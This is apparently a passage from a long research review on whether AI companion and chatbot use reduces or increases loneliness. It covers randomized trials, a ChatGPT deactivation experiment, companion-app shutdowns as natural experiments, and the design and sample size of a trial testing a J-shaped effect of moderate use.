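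- The estimates of 0.09 and 0.01 differ by 0.08, close to the 0.06 that the researchers found when they compared the two topics directly. If the policy estimate were really 0.165, the difference would be about 0.16, well outside the interval for the direct comparison.

The policy result is still statistically significant with the likely correction, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison. The result on goodbyes doesn't either. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% of those who had talked to it for a month did so. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once. This may be a sign of attachment, or the people who signed up for a month may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI from the start.

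### Why the trials disagree

The trials compare AI with different alternatives and measure loneliness at different times, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

| Trial | AI companion or chatbot compared with | Loneliness measured | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | YouTube, a journal, a task assistant or nothing | Right after a chat | Less lonely |
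| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatting with a human stranger | Right after a chat | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | One sentence a day in a journal | Day 15 | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a fellow student | Day 15 | Lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Four times in 21 days | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | After about 28 days | Lonelier |
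| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the chatbot | Over four weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the AI | After four weeks | No discernible difference |

The same result can look like a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the comparison group. Suppose people who chat with an AI for two weeks go from 50 to 49 on a loneliness scale. People who keep a journal also finish at 49, people who text a peer finish at 45, and people given no activity rise to 51. Chatting with the AI then reduces loneliness by 2 points compared with no activity, has no effect compared with keeping a journal, and leaves people 4 points lonelier than texting a peer does.

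The most useful comparison depends on what someone wants to know. A university deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or a scheme that pairs up new students needs the comparison with a peer. Someone deciding whether to start chatting with an AI needs the comparison with life as usual, because that is their alternative. Comparisons with word games or journals help explain why an effect occurs, because these activities take up time in a similar way without offering company.

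Researchers can't answer any of these questions by measuring a fall in loneliness without a comparison group. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported becoming less lonely. People often join such programmes when they are feeling particularly bad, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway.

Control groups in these trials are free to keep using whatever AI they already use, so in 2026 "life as usual" includes a good deal of it. The more people talk to chatbots without being asked, the smaller the difference in use that a trial can create between its groups, and the harder it is to detect a benefit or a harm.

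Novelty probably explains part of the gap between the 15-minute experiments and the month-long trials. Kirk and colleagues measured mood just before and after each conversation, and the warm versions lifted it by an average of 2.5 points more than the cold ones (1.4 to 3.7). The lift from the warm versions shrank by about 0.12 points per session, or more than 2 points over the month. A trial that ended after the first conversation would have measured the effect at its largest. Novelty can't explain why people in the French trial became lonelier than the control group, because a benefit that wears off should leave them where they began.

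Expectations are hard to remove because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. A participant who has heard that AI is bad for lonely people may report feeling lonelier after a month of it, while one who has spent three weeks on word games has no reason to report a change in either direction. In the trials by Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues, everyone talked to an AI, so expectations about AI should have been much the same in every group. Neither trial found that the version of the AI mattered for loneliness or social health. Some outcomes in the French trial, such as whether a participant ate dinner alone, are less open to suggestion than feelings of loneliness.

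Two trials that differ only in when they question people can get different results. A person can feel less lonely at the end of every conversation with an AI companion but lonelier at the end of the month, if the conversations replace evenings with friends. In that case, the immediate relief that De Freitas and colleagues found and the harm that Fréget and colleagues found would both be real effects of the same habit, and supporters and critics of AI companions could each cite a sound experiment.

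Four weeks is also short compared with the use that surveys describe, which often goes back a year or more. A shy person might need months of practice with a chatbot before making a new friend, and it might take just as long for friends to stop calling someone who keeps turning down their invitations. These trials can't show either effect, and nobody knows which is more common.

### Companions and therapy chatbots

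Therapy chatbots are a different product from companions, so evidence about them doesn't settle whether companionship helps. A therapy chatbot takes people through exercises meant to relieve a problem such as depression or anxiety, and it succeeds if the person needs it less. A companion offers an open-ended relationship with no particular task. Users can easily confuse the two because both may be warm and patient, and many people use a general assistant for both purposes. Kirk and colleagues make this distinction, saying that their AI represents general-purpose assistants that people use for emotional support, not AI trained for therapy.

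De Freitas describes a six-week trial of a wellness-oriented AI companion among college students. Students who received the app had better emotional and general wellbeing, were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those who didn't. This is the most favourable result from any of the longer trials, and it conflicts with the French finding if both products count as companions.

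The app's purpose may explain the difference. A programme designed to improve students' wellbeing might encourage them to sleep, exercise or join a society, while the French participants chose their own tool and talked about whatever was on their minds. Students who receive a wellness app also know it is supposed to make them feel better, and a comparison group with no app controls for that expectation less well than a group given word games or a journal would. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one group the wellness programme through a chatbot and another group the same programme without one.

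## Studies in which AI is taken away

If AI use itself causes a J-shaped curve, stopping should make moderate users worse off and heavy users better off. Suppose the same people would average 19 on a loneliness scale with no AI, 17 with moderate use and 21 with heavy use. Moderate users who stop should become 2 points lonelier, and heavy users 2 points less lonely. If only heavy use does harm, stopping should help heavy users and not affect moderate users. If AI has no effect, stopping shouldn't change anyone's loneliness.

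An average over all users can hide this pattern. In a trial with equal numbers of moderate and heavy users, the two changes would cancel out, and stopping would seem to do nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of stopping across starting levels of use.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign existing users to stop using a technology for a time. Zhao and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, ran one with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They asked 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. All had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

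The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, after allowing for where each group started.

| Outcome | Two weeks off compared with one day off | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
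| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

Mood and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly. When Zhao and colleagues asked the treatment group how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. This may explain why they became less lonely, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to socialise more, so they can't be sure.

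The loneliness gap was larger at the follow-up than during the trial, but the follow-up estimate is imprecise (95% interval about −0.30 to −0.03), so there is no good evidence that the effect grew. It is unclear why the gap lasted. The treatment group said they were still using AI less than the control group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

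More of the treatment group (85.9%) than of the control group (74.3%) completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, perhaps because the treatment group could earn a bonus of $80 and the control group only $5.71. If the people who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, the control group would have lost more of its less lonely members and looked lonelier. To create the whole 0.10 SD gap, the dropouts would have to have been about 0.85 SD less lonely than those who stayed, which is unlikely.

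A more plausible worry is that people who felt lonelier without ChatGPT dropped out. If the 43 people missing from the treatment group were 0.7 SD lonelier than those who remained, the benefit would disappear. A difference half that size would cut it in half. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts, but this corrects only for characteristics they measured.

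Participants' expectations could also have influenced their answers. The control group gave up AI for a day, so everyone was in a study about stopping, but people who gave it up for two weeks had more reason to expect to feel different.

### What the experiment can show about a J

Stopping AI use reduced the average participant's loneliness, which is the opposite of what a J predicts for moderate users. The study required only 15 minutes of use a day, so the sample could include many people whom other studies would call moderate users. But participants mostly used ChatGPT for work. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

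The trial therefore took away very little AI companionship. It is better evidence that AI can make people lonelier without offering them company, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know. People who rely on a chatbot for company might also want much more than $40 a week to give it up, so the trial may have missed the users who would be hurt most by losing it.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the effect of stopping AI use on loneliness varied with how much time people had spent using AI each day, and found that it didn't (β = 0.002, p = 0.97). Here β is how much the effect changes as daily use increases. If the J were causal, heavy users should gain more from stopping than moderate users, so this result is slight evidence against a causal J.

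The estimate is imprecise, though. Judging from the reported p-values, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.09. If β refers to an increase of one SD in daily use, stopping could have reduced loneliness by 0.19 SD in people one SD above average use and by only 0.01 SD in people one SD below it. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an overall effect of 0.3 SD, and detecting whether the effect differs between lighter and heavier users usually takes many more people.

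The test also assumes that the effect of stopping changes by the same amount with every additional minute of use. Suppose the trial had equal numbers of light, medium and heavy users, and stopping made the light and heavy users 0.2 SD less lonely but the medium users 0.1 SD lonelier. The average effect would be −0.10 SD and a straight line fitted to the three groups would be flat, as in the Stanford results, even though the medium users would have been better off keeping ChatGPT.

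Stopping AI use reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (β = −0.109, p = 0.02). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of these users' routines, but people who signed up early may also differ from those who signed up later. How many years someone has used ChatGPT is also a different measure from how many minutes a day they use it.

### Why stopping isn't starting in reverse

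The left arm of a J concerns what happens when a non-user starts, but a trial that asks people to stop using AI can't include non-users. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that joining and quitting can have effects of different sizes because past use can still affect people after they quit. A teenager who learned on social media to compare herself with everyone she meets may keep doing so after three weeks offline.

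A trial in which people stop using a chatbot could miss lasting effects of having used it. Someone who has asked a chatbot for advice for two years may have lost touch with the friends who used to give it. Two weeks without the chatbot won't bring those friends back, so the trial would understate the harm. Similarly, if a shy person gains confidence by practising conversations with a chatbot and keeps that confidence after giving it up, the trial will show no benefit from having used it.

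Felton also distinguishes the effect of one person quitting AI from the effect of everyone quitting. In the Stanford trial, participants could ask colleagues for help, but those colleagues could still ask ChatGPT and had no new reason to ask the participants. If a whole office gave up AI, each person might gain more company. The effect of changing alone is the relevant one for someone deciding how much to use a chatbot while everyone else carries on as before.

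Stopping is disruptive at first. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants were frustrated, put off tasks and felt awkward asking people for help, although some found the human help better. They were reacting to losing a work tool, and losing a companion might feel different. But researchers who ended a trial after a few days could mistake this disruption for the loss of a benefit, and so find a false left arm. In the Stanford trial, the difference in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, so a shorter trial would have shown less of the change.

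### Facebook and Instagram

Zhao and colleagues modelled their design on social media trials. The largest of these was *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, in which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They too required at least 15 minutes of use a day. They paid 27% of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week.

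The longer break from Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. The longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The Stanford trial was too small to detect effects of this size. At its two-week follow-up, mood was 0.076 SD better among the people who had given up AI for longer, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. This difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes an effect as large as Facebook's.

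The people who left Facebook or Instagram spent most or all of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, whereas the people who gave up AI reported seeing others more. This may be because people use ChatGPT for questions that a friend or colleague could answer, while one feed can easily replace another. Allcott and colleagues had records of app use, but the Stanford team relied on participants' own reports of their social lives.

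Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with non-experimental methods and compared the results with the experiment's. The non-experimental estimates were biased in unpredictable directions, which suggests that researchers can't correct a survey of AI use by assuming that the true effect is smaller.

### Platform changes as natural experiments

Companies often withdraw AI companions for reasons unrelated to research. Researchers could use such a withdrawal as an instrumental variable, as they use genes in studies of drinking. But losing a companion can itself be upsetting, so the withdrawal may affect loneliness other than through changes in how much people use AI.

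*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 platform changes between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, message limits and age restrictions. For 19 of these changes, it analyses about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. It measures distress with automatic classifiers and uses three unrelated or more general forums to account for wider changes in mood.

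After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the interval for suicidal thoughts just included no change. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average change. Loneliness rose more when a change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.

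These figures probably overstate the typical reaction. Unless a change cut off access completely, Do and colleagues included it only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. The mood of a forum can also change because different people are posting. Someone who loses a companion and feels fine may stop visiting, while distressed users post every day.

The study also didn't measure how much anyone used AI before or after a change. It can show how a community reacted to a disruption, but can't separate moderate users from heavy users or estimate the effect of using AI less.

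### When the start of use is really a crisis

An earlier study of Reddit users shows how easily a platform change can distort a comparison. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified people who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. Matching them with similar Reddit users left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups: people who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants, and people who discussed neither.

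The analysis used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. This removes lasting differences between the groups, provided the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in each comparison group. Expressions of suicidal thoughts also rose more among Replika users.

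However, the dividing date was a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may have come months after they started using the app. The researchers found their Replika users through posts written from January 2023 onwards. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, which upset many users. Some people may have joined a forum because of the removal, so changes after their first post could reflect their reaction to it rather than the effect of starting to use Replika. The comparison groups can't correct for an event that affected only Replika users. Yuan and colleagues mention the removal when discussing how these relationships end, but don't consider it as an explanation for their own results.

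The way the researchers collected posts creates another problem. They used people's entire Reddit histories, which would include their posts in the Replika forums, and by definition nobody had posted there before the dividing date. In one post the researchers paraphrase, someone who is losing friends and feels lonely asks whether Replika could help. A classifier would probably count that as a new expression of loneliness after the person took up Replika, even though the loneliness came first.

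Excluding posts in the Replika forums would help with this problem, and excluding people who first appeared there in early 2023 would show how much the crisis mattered. Even then, the results would cover only people who talk about their companion in public, and the data would not include how much they use it.

### Why grief doesn't measure a benefit

Some people grieve when they lose an AI companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who held digital funerals after the Soulmate app shut down, and several who called Character.AI's ban on minors "absolute hell". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, notes that little research yet exists on how people experience such losses.

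People can badly miss an AI companion that did them no good. Their grief reflects the change from life just before the loss to life just after it, while the benefit of a companion is the difference between having one and never having had one. Suppose a man would score 50 for loneliness if he had never used a companion app, and he also scores 50 while using one. When the app shuts down, his score rises to 56 for a month and then returns to 50. A study of the shutdown would find that losing the companion made him 6 points lonelier, although having it had never made him less lonely.

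Alcohol is a more extreme example. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become dangerously ill, but that doesn't mean the drinking was good for their health.

How a company ends a service can also affect how much people grieve. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that a conversation with an AI would end. In their own data, the odds of expressing loneliness rose 49% more after changes in which the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Warnings and export tools don't change how much good the companion did beforehand, so the distress that follows can't directly measure that good.

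The opposite mistake is also possible. A person who has benefited from a chatbot may not miss it, perhaps because it helped them make friends they still have.

### Which events come closest

The best natural experiment would change how much people use a companion while leaving the companion itself alone. The table compares some candidates.

| Event | Effect on use | Other ways it could affect loneliness |
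|---|---|---|
| Outage of a companion app | Stops for a few hours | Frustration |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play | Unclear, since the companion stayed available | Grief at a changed companion |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Unclear, since ChatGPT stayed available | Grief at losing a particular model |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Stops, unless users move elsewhere | Grief at losing the companion |
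| Character.AI's two-hour daily limit for minors | Falls among heavy users | Anger, or dread of the coming ban |
| Removal of the SpicyChat app from iPhones | Probably falls a little | Worry about the app's future |

Outages are useful because their timing has little to do with any one user's life. Researchers with usage logs could check whether people who usually chat for twenty minutes felt worse that evening and people who usually chat for four hours felt better. But an outage of a few hours is too short to change friendships or general loneliness. Outages caused by faults in shared internet infrastructure are less useful because they also affect other services. For example, the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, which Oh and colleagues mention, disrupted much more than ChatGPT.

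Changes to an AI companion's personality are poor instruments for the amount of use because they can affect wellbeing without changing use. After Replika changed in February 2023, someone could have talked to it for as long as before and still been unhappy because it no longer behaved like the partner they knew.

Character.AI's age restrictions are more promising because they create a cutoff at 18. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Users just under and just over 18 should be similar in most ways, so researchers could compare how their loneliness changed. But some minors will have lied about their age, and turning 18 can bring other changes, such as leaving school. The comparison would also include the grief of minors who lost their companions.

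Before the full ban, Character.AI limited minors to two hours of conversation a day. Of these events, this limit comes closest to testing the right arm, because it moved heavy users towards moderate use without taking their companions away. Suppose 17-year-olds who had been chatting for four hours a day cut down to two, and became 1 point less lonely relative to 18-year-olds who had also been chatting for four hours. The effect would be half a point per hour. But if the 17-year-olds spent one of the lost hours talking to ChatGPT, their total use fell by only one hour, and the effect would be a full point per hour. Researchers would therefore have needed to measure use across all chatbots, and they would have had only a few weeks to do so, while users knew that a ban was coming.

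Researchers could use SpicyChat's removal from iPhones to test the effect of a smaller reduction in use. iPhone users could continue the relationship with their companion on the web, though less conveniently. If Android users kept their app, researchers could compare how loneliness changed in the two groups. However, the difference in use might be too small to reveal an effect on loneliness, and Do and colleagues report that users complained about losing mobile access.

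When a company shuts down because it has run out of money, the timing has little to do with any one user's mood. Do and colleagues give the example of Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children, and closed after a funding round collapsed. But a shutdown takes the companion away altogether, so researchers couldn't separate the effect of using it less from grief at losing it.

Taking AI away affects only people who already use it. To learn whether a non-user should start, researchers need an event that gives people AI companions for the first time, such as a phone company offering a free one in some regions before others.

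## Designing a study of moderate use

Researchers can give an AI companion to randomly chosen people and compare them with others who go without. The existing trials either did this for a few weeks with light use or took AI away from people who already used it. Testing the whole J requires randomly assigning people to no use, moderate use or heavy use, and none of the trials did that.

### People, dose and duration

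Lonely adults who have never used AI for company are the best choice for a first trial, because they are deciding whether to start and the left arm of the J matters most to them. The researchers would need to ask about past use and exclude people who have tried a companion and quit. Current light users are easier to recruit, but researchers can learn what their use does only by asking them to change it. The public worries most about adolescents, and results from adults may not apply to them. But a trial with minors needs parental consent, and Character.AI no longer allows minors open-ended chat.

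The moderate dose could be a fixed amount, such as 15 minutes every day, or a cap, such as 30 minutes a day. With a fixed amount, everyone gets roughly the same dose, but they have to chat even when they don't want to. A cap is closer to a rule that a company, a parent or a careful user might adopt, though some people will use much less than it allows. Participants in the French trial were told to discuss their feelings and concerns, which may have led them to brood, so a new trial should let participants talk about whatever they like.

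Friendships take months to grow or fade, so researchers should measure loneliness after at least six months. A trial of that length is feasible. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month trial in which 280 people were given a human exercise partner, one of two kinds of AI partner, or no partner.

With these choices, the estimand for the left arm is the average effect on loneliness, after six months, of giving lonely adults who have never used AI for company a companion capped at 30 minutes a day, compared with not giving them one. The average includes people who lose interest in the first week.

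### Starting a little and cutting down to a little

Two people may each use a chatbot for 20 minutes a day, one after just starting and the other after cutting down from three hours. The first wanted to know whether to start, and the second whether to cut down or stop altogether. A trial needs to recruit non-users to answer the first question and heavy users to answer the second.

The Spanish alcohol trial UNATI likewise tests only cutting down or stopping. Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues (2026), in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, rule out encouraging any participant to start drinking or to drink more.

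In the experiment reported in *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use* (2022), researchers asked 200 German users to give up their phones for a week and 226 to use them for an hour less each day, while 193 carried on as usual. Both changes reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety and raised life satisfaction. Most effects were stronger and lasted better over four months in the group that only cut down.

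This doesn't establish that moderate use is best, because the people who gave up their phones got them back after a week. The four-month results therefore mostly compare the effects of two instructions rather than two levels of use. People can make a habit of using their phones for an hour less, but the week without a phone was temporary. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* adds that participants reported their own screen time, which is unreliable, and that the researchers didn't measure loneliness. Since everyone already had a smartphone, the experiment also can't show whether someone without one should get one.

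Trials in which non-users start using AI may soon become harder to run. Zhao and colleagues point out that as fewer non-users remain, researchers will have to rely more on experiments that take AI away from people who already use it.

### Four groups

The trial needs three levels of use and a comparison activity.

| Group | What participants do | What a comparison with the capped group tests |
|---|---|---|
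| No companion | Carry on as usual | The left arm |
| Capped use | Use a companion for up to 30 minutes a day | – |
| Unrestricted use | Use the same companion without a limit | The right arm |
| Another activity | Write a journal or text another person for up to 30 minutes a day | Whether the AI does more than the activity would |

A journaling group would help show what the AI's replies add, while a group that texts a peer would be more useful to a university or charity. Including both would require a fifth group.

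The weak point of this plan is the unrestricted group, because most people who have just received a companion won't become heavy users. Long sessions were rare even among the regular users Liu and colleagues surveyed. If only 30% of the unrestricted group went over the cap, the two groups would hardly differ, and the trial would need about eleven times as many people to detect the effect of heavy use as it would if everyone in that group went over.

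The researchers could solve this by recruiting a second set of participants who already chat for more than two hours a day and randomly assigning them to the same four groups. Unrestricted use is already normal for these people. The non-users would then provide the best test of the left arm of the J, and the heavy users of the right arm.

### Why both contrasts must hold

A causal J requires moderate use to be better than no use and heavy use to be worse than moderate use. Suppose average loneliness at the end of the study is 50 in the group with no AI companion and 53 among heavy users. If moderate users finish at 48, the result is a J. If they finish at 50, only heavy use is harmful, and if they finish at 51.5, moderate use is harmful too. The difference between heavy use and no use is 3 points in all three cases, so that comparison alone can't distinguish them.

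The researchers need to compare the moderate group with each of the other two groups separately, and both differences have to be statistically significant. It isn't enough for the moderate group to have the lowest average of the three, because that would happen by chance a third of the time even if AI had no effect. Running two tests doesn't call for a stricter threshold, because a false J would appear only if every difference that isn't real passed its test by chance.

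If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect and the groups are the same size, it has only about a 69% chance of detecting both. Raising that to 80% takes about a quarter more people per group. Fewer extra people are needed if heavy use does much more harm than moderate use does good, as a J implies, because the difference between moderate and heavy use is then easy to detect.

Suppose the trial finds that starting moderate use helps non-users and cutting down helps heavy users. The results would support good advice for both groups, but they wouldn't show a J in either. Even moderate use may do nothing for the people who become heavy users. A J among heavy users would also require those capped at 30 minutes to do better than those who stopped, and even then the difference might partly reflect distress at losing a companion.

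### Keeping track of use

Participants chose how long to chat in the MIT Media Lab's trial with OpenAI. Assigning each participant an amount of use instead works only if the researchers can check how much people actually use AI.

Researchers can track how much participants use AI in several ways. Guingrich and Graziano asked for time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, which is cheap but tedious over six months. Account checks like those in the Stanford trial cover every device but miss conversations in other apps. If researchers provide the companion themselves, they can log every minute of its use, but they won't see what participants say to other chatbots. The no-companion group needs monitoring as well, since some of its members will start using AI on their own.

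UNATI faces a similar problem, because people under-report how much they drink. It tests hair and urine samples from 600 participants for traces of alcohol, and tells all participants that it will check their reports against objective measures. An AI trial could monitor every device used by a random subsample of participants, use the results to estimate the error in everyone else's reports, and tell all participants about the checks.

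People may say different things in a conversation if they know someone will read it. Guingrich and Graziano therefore waited until the end of their study to ask for permission to collect the chats. Researchers could log minutes of use from the start, with consent, and request the text later.

### People who don't do as asked

The main analysis should be by intention to treat, which counts everyone in their assigned group, because people who stick with a companion for six months may be the ones who like it. Zhao and colleagues found that 81% of those who finished two weeks without AI complied fully, as did 92% of those who gave it up for a day. Compliance would probably be lower over six months.

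Researchers can estimate the effect on people who did change their behaviour by dividing the difference in average loneliness between the groups by the difference in the share who used the companion. Researchers call this the complier average causal effect, and Hesser (2020) explains it without much mathematics in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*.

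*CACE closed* lists the assumptions behind this method. Assignment must be independent of the outcomes people would have had, and nobody may respond to assignment by doing the opposite of what they were asked. One person's assignment mustn't affect another's outcome. Assignment also mustn't affect people whose use it doesn't change. This assumption would fail if, for example, reminders made a man who never opens the app feel guilty.

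### Encouraging use instead of assigning it

When researchers can't stop people from using a service, they can encourage a randomly chosen group to use it, which is called a randomized encouragement design. *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning* describes a pilot trial of a service open to anyone in Bungoma County, Kenya, in which researchers texted a random half of 112 women an invitation to try it. In this kind of trial, some invited people don't use the service and some uninvited people do, but researchers can still compare the two groups if the invitation increases use.

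For AI companions, the encouragement could be a free subscription. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) explains that a random encouragement can serve as an instrumental variable if it affects the outcome only through what people choose to use. The comparison is easier to run than a strict trial and closer to ordinary life.

A study with a single encouragement can miss a J-shaped effect. *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) discusses treatments that come in several doses. Dividing the difference in outcome between groups by the difference in average dose gives a weighted average of the effects of every dose increase that people made. If the effect changes with the dose, this average can have the opposite sign from the effect of interest.

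Suppose a free subscription leads 20% of people to go from no use to moderate use, which lowers each person's loneliness by 2 points. It leads another 10% to go from moderate to heavy use, which raises each person's loneliness by 4 points. The average change is

0.20 × (−2) + 0.10 × 4 = 0.

The trial would find no effect although both arms of the J were real.

Classifying people only as users or non-users doesn't fix this, because moving from moderate to heavy use changes loneliness without changing the classification. Rose and Shem-Tov show that the classification is valid if the encouragement only brings in new users and doesn't increase anyone else's use. A study could meet this condition by recruiting non-users and giving the companion only to the encouraged group. The result would still average over everyone who started, whether they settled at ten minutes a day or three hours, though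 a subscription with a usage cap would narrow that range.

### The smallest effect that matters

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their plan, including the smallest effect they consider important. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that they should justify this threshold on practical grounds. For loneliness, 0.10 SD is a reasonable choice, because even a benefit that few people would notice may be worthwhile if it comes from something cheap that millions use. A smaller threshold would make the trial much more expensive, and a trial designed around a larger one could miss effects as large as many that surveys report.

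The threshold also lets researchers distinguish "no important effect" from "we can't tell". To show that moderate use has no important effect, they need an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough alone.

Suppose the trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. Its 90% interval extends about 0.06 on each side of the estimate. An estimate of −0.01 gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.05, so any benefit or harm is too small to matter. An estimate of −0.05 gives an interval from −0.11 to 0.01, which leaves open whether there is a benefit that matters. If moderate use had no effect, the trial would have about a 75% chance of ruling out an important effect.

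### How many people

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size. With an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from aiming for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table starts from an effect of 0.10 SD and adjusts the number for what is likely to happen in a real trial.

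| Step | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does as asked and finishes | 15.7 ÷ 0.10² | 1,570 |
| Actual use differs by 80 percentage points, such as 90% against 10% | ÷ 0.80² | about 2,450 |
| One person in five drops out | ÷ 0.80 | about 3,070 |
| The analysis adjusts for starting loneliness, which correlates at 0.7 with final loneliness | × (1 − 0.70²) | about 1,560 |

The second step divides by the square of the difference in use because halving that difference halves the average effect, and detecting half the effect takes four times as many people. The economist David McKenzie calls this the inverse-square rule in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. A study whose encouragement raised use by only 10 percentage points would need 100 times as many people as one with full compliance, or 157,000 per group before the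 other adjustments.

McKenzie adds that the rule is too pessimistic when the people who would benefit most are also the most likely to take part. The opposite may be true of AI companions, since the most isolated people could be the least likely to open the app.

The last step nearly cancels the previous two. A person's loneliness at the start predicts much of their loneliness at the end, and removing that predictable part makes the companion's effect easier to detect. Starting scores vary less in a sample chosen for being lonely, so their correlation with final scores will probably be below 0.7. If it is 0.5, the trial would need about 2,300 people per group.

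Four groups of 1,560 make about 6,240 people, and recruiting heavy users as well as non-users doubles that to roughly 12,500, about the size of the French trial's sample. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social programmes, notes that an equal split usually gives the most statistical power but that there are exceptions. This design is an exception because the capped group is in all three main comparisons. Making that group about 1.7 times as large as each of the others would give the same precision with about 7% fewer people.

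The required sample size depends heavily on drop-out and compliance. If 40% dropped out instead of 20%, the trial would need about 2,090 people per group. Only 37.1% of Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users responded to a second survey after about a year, and a year-long trial with that response rate would need about 3,370 per group. If actual use differed between the groups by only 50 percentage points, the six-month trial would need about 4,000 per group.

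The groups in a trial may differ less than planned. In UNATI, researchers wanted the two groups to differ by at least 9 or 10 grams of alcohol a day after a year, but early participants differed by 6.2 grams. In an ordinary test for a difference between groups, that shortfall would more than double the number of people needed.

### Drop-out, friends and software updates

Drop-out is a bigger problem when more people leave one group than another. If an extra tenth of the capped group left because they felt worse, and they were 0.5 SD lonelier than those who stayed, moderate use would look about 0.06 SD better than it was. That is more than half the effect the trial is designed to detect.

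People who stop using the companion can stay in the study, so researchers should keep contacting them. They should also pay every group equally for answering the questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues gave their control group one day without AI partly to make drop-out more even across groups, but the unequal bonuses may have made it less even.

Time with other people should be a separate outcome. If capped users become less lonely but see their friends less, readers need to know both. Zhao and colleagues asked participants on eleven days how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Researchers who want to know whether spending less time with people explains any harm should measure that time before the final loneliness score, but shouldn't adjust for it in the main analysis.

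An AI companion can also affect people who never use it. Before random assignment, each participant could name a friend or relative willing to answer a few questions about loneliness and time spent with the participant. If the friends of participants with capped use became lonelier than the friends of those with no companion, the companions would probably be the cause.

This works less well if the friends are also in the trial. In a university hall, a student without an AI companion may see less of the neighbours because they have one, so comparing the two would miss part of the harm. Researchers could instead assign whole halls to each group, but this needs more people because students in the same hall resemble one another. With 20 participants per hall and a correlation of 0.02 between students in the same hall, the sample would have to be 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as large.

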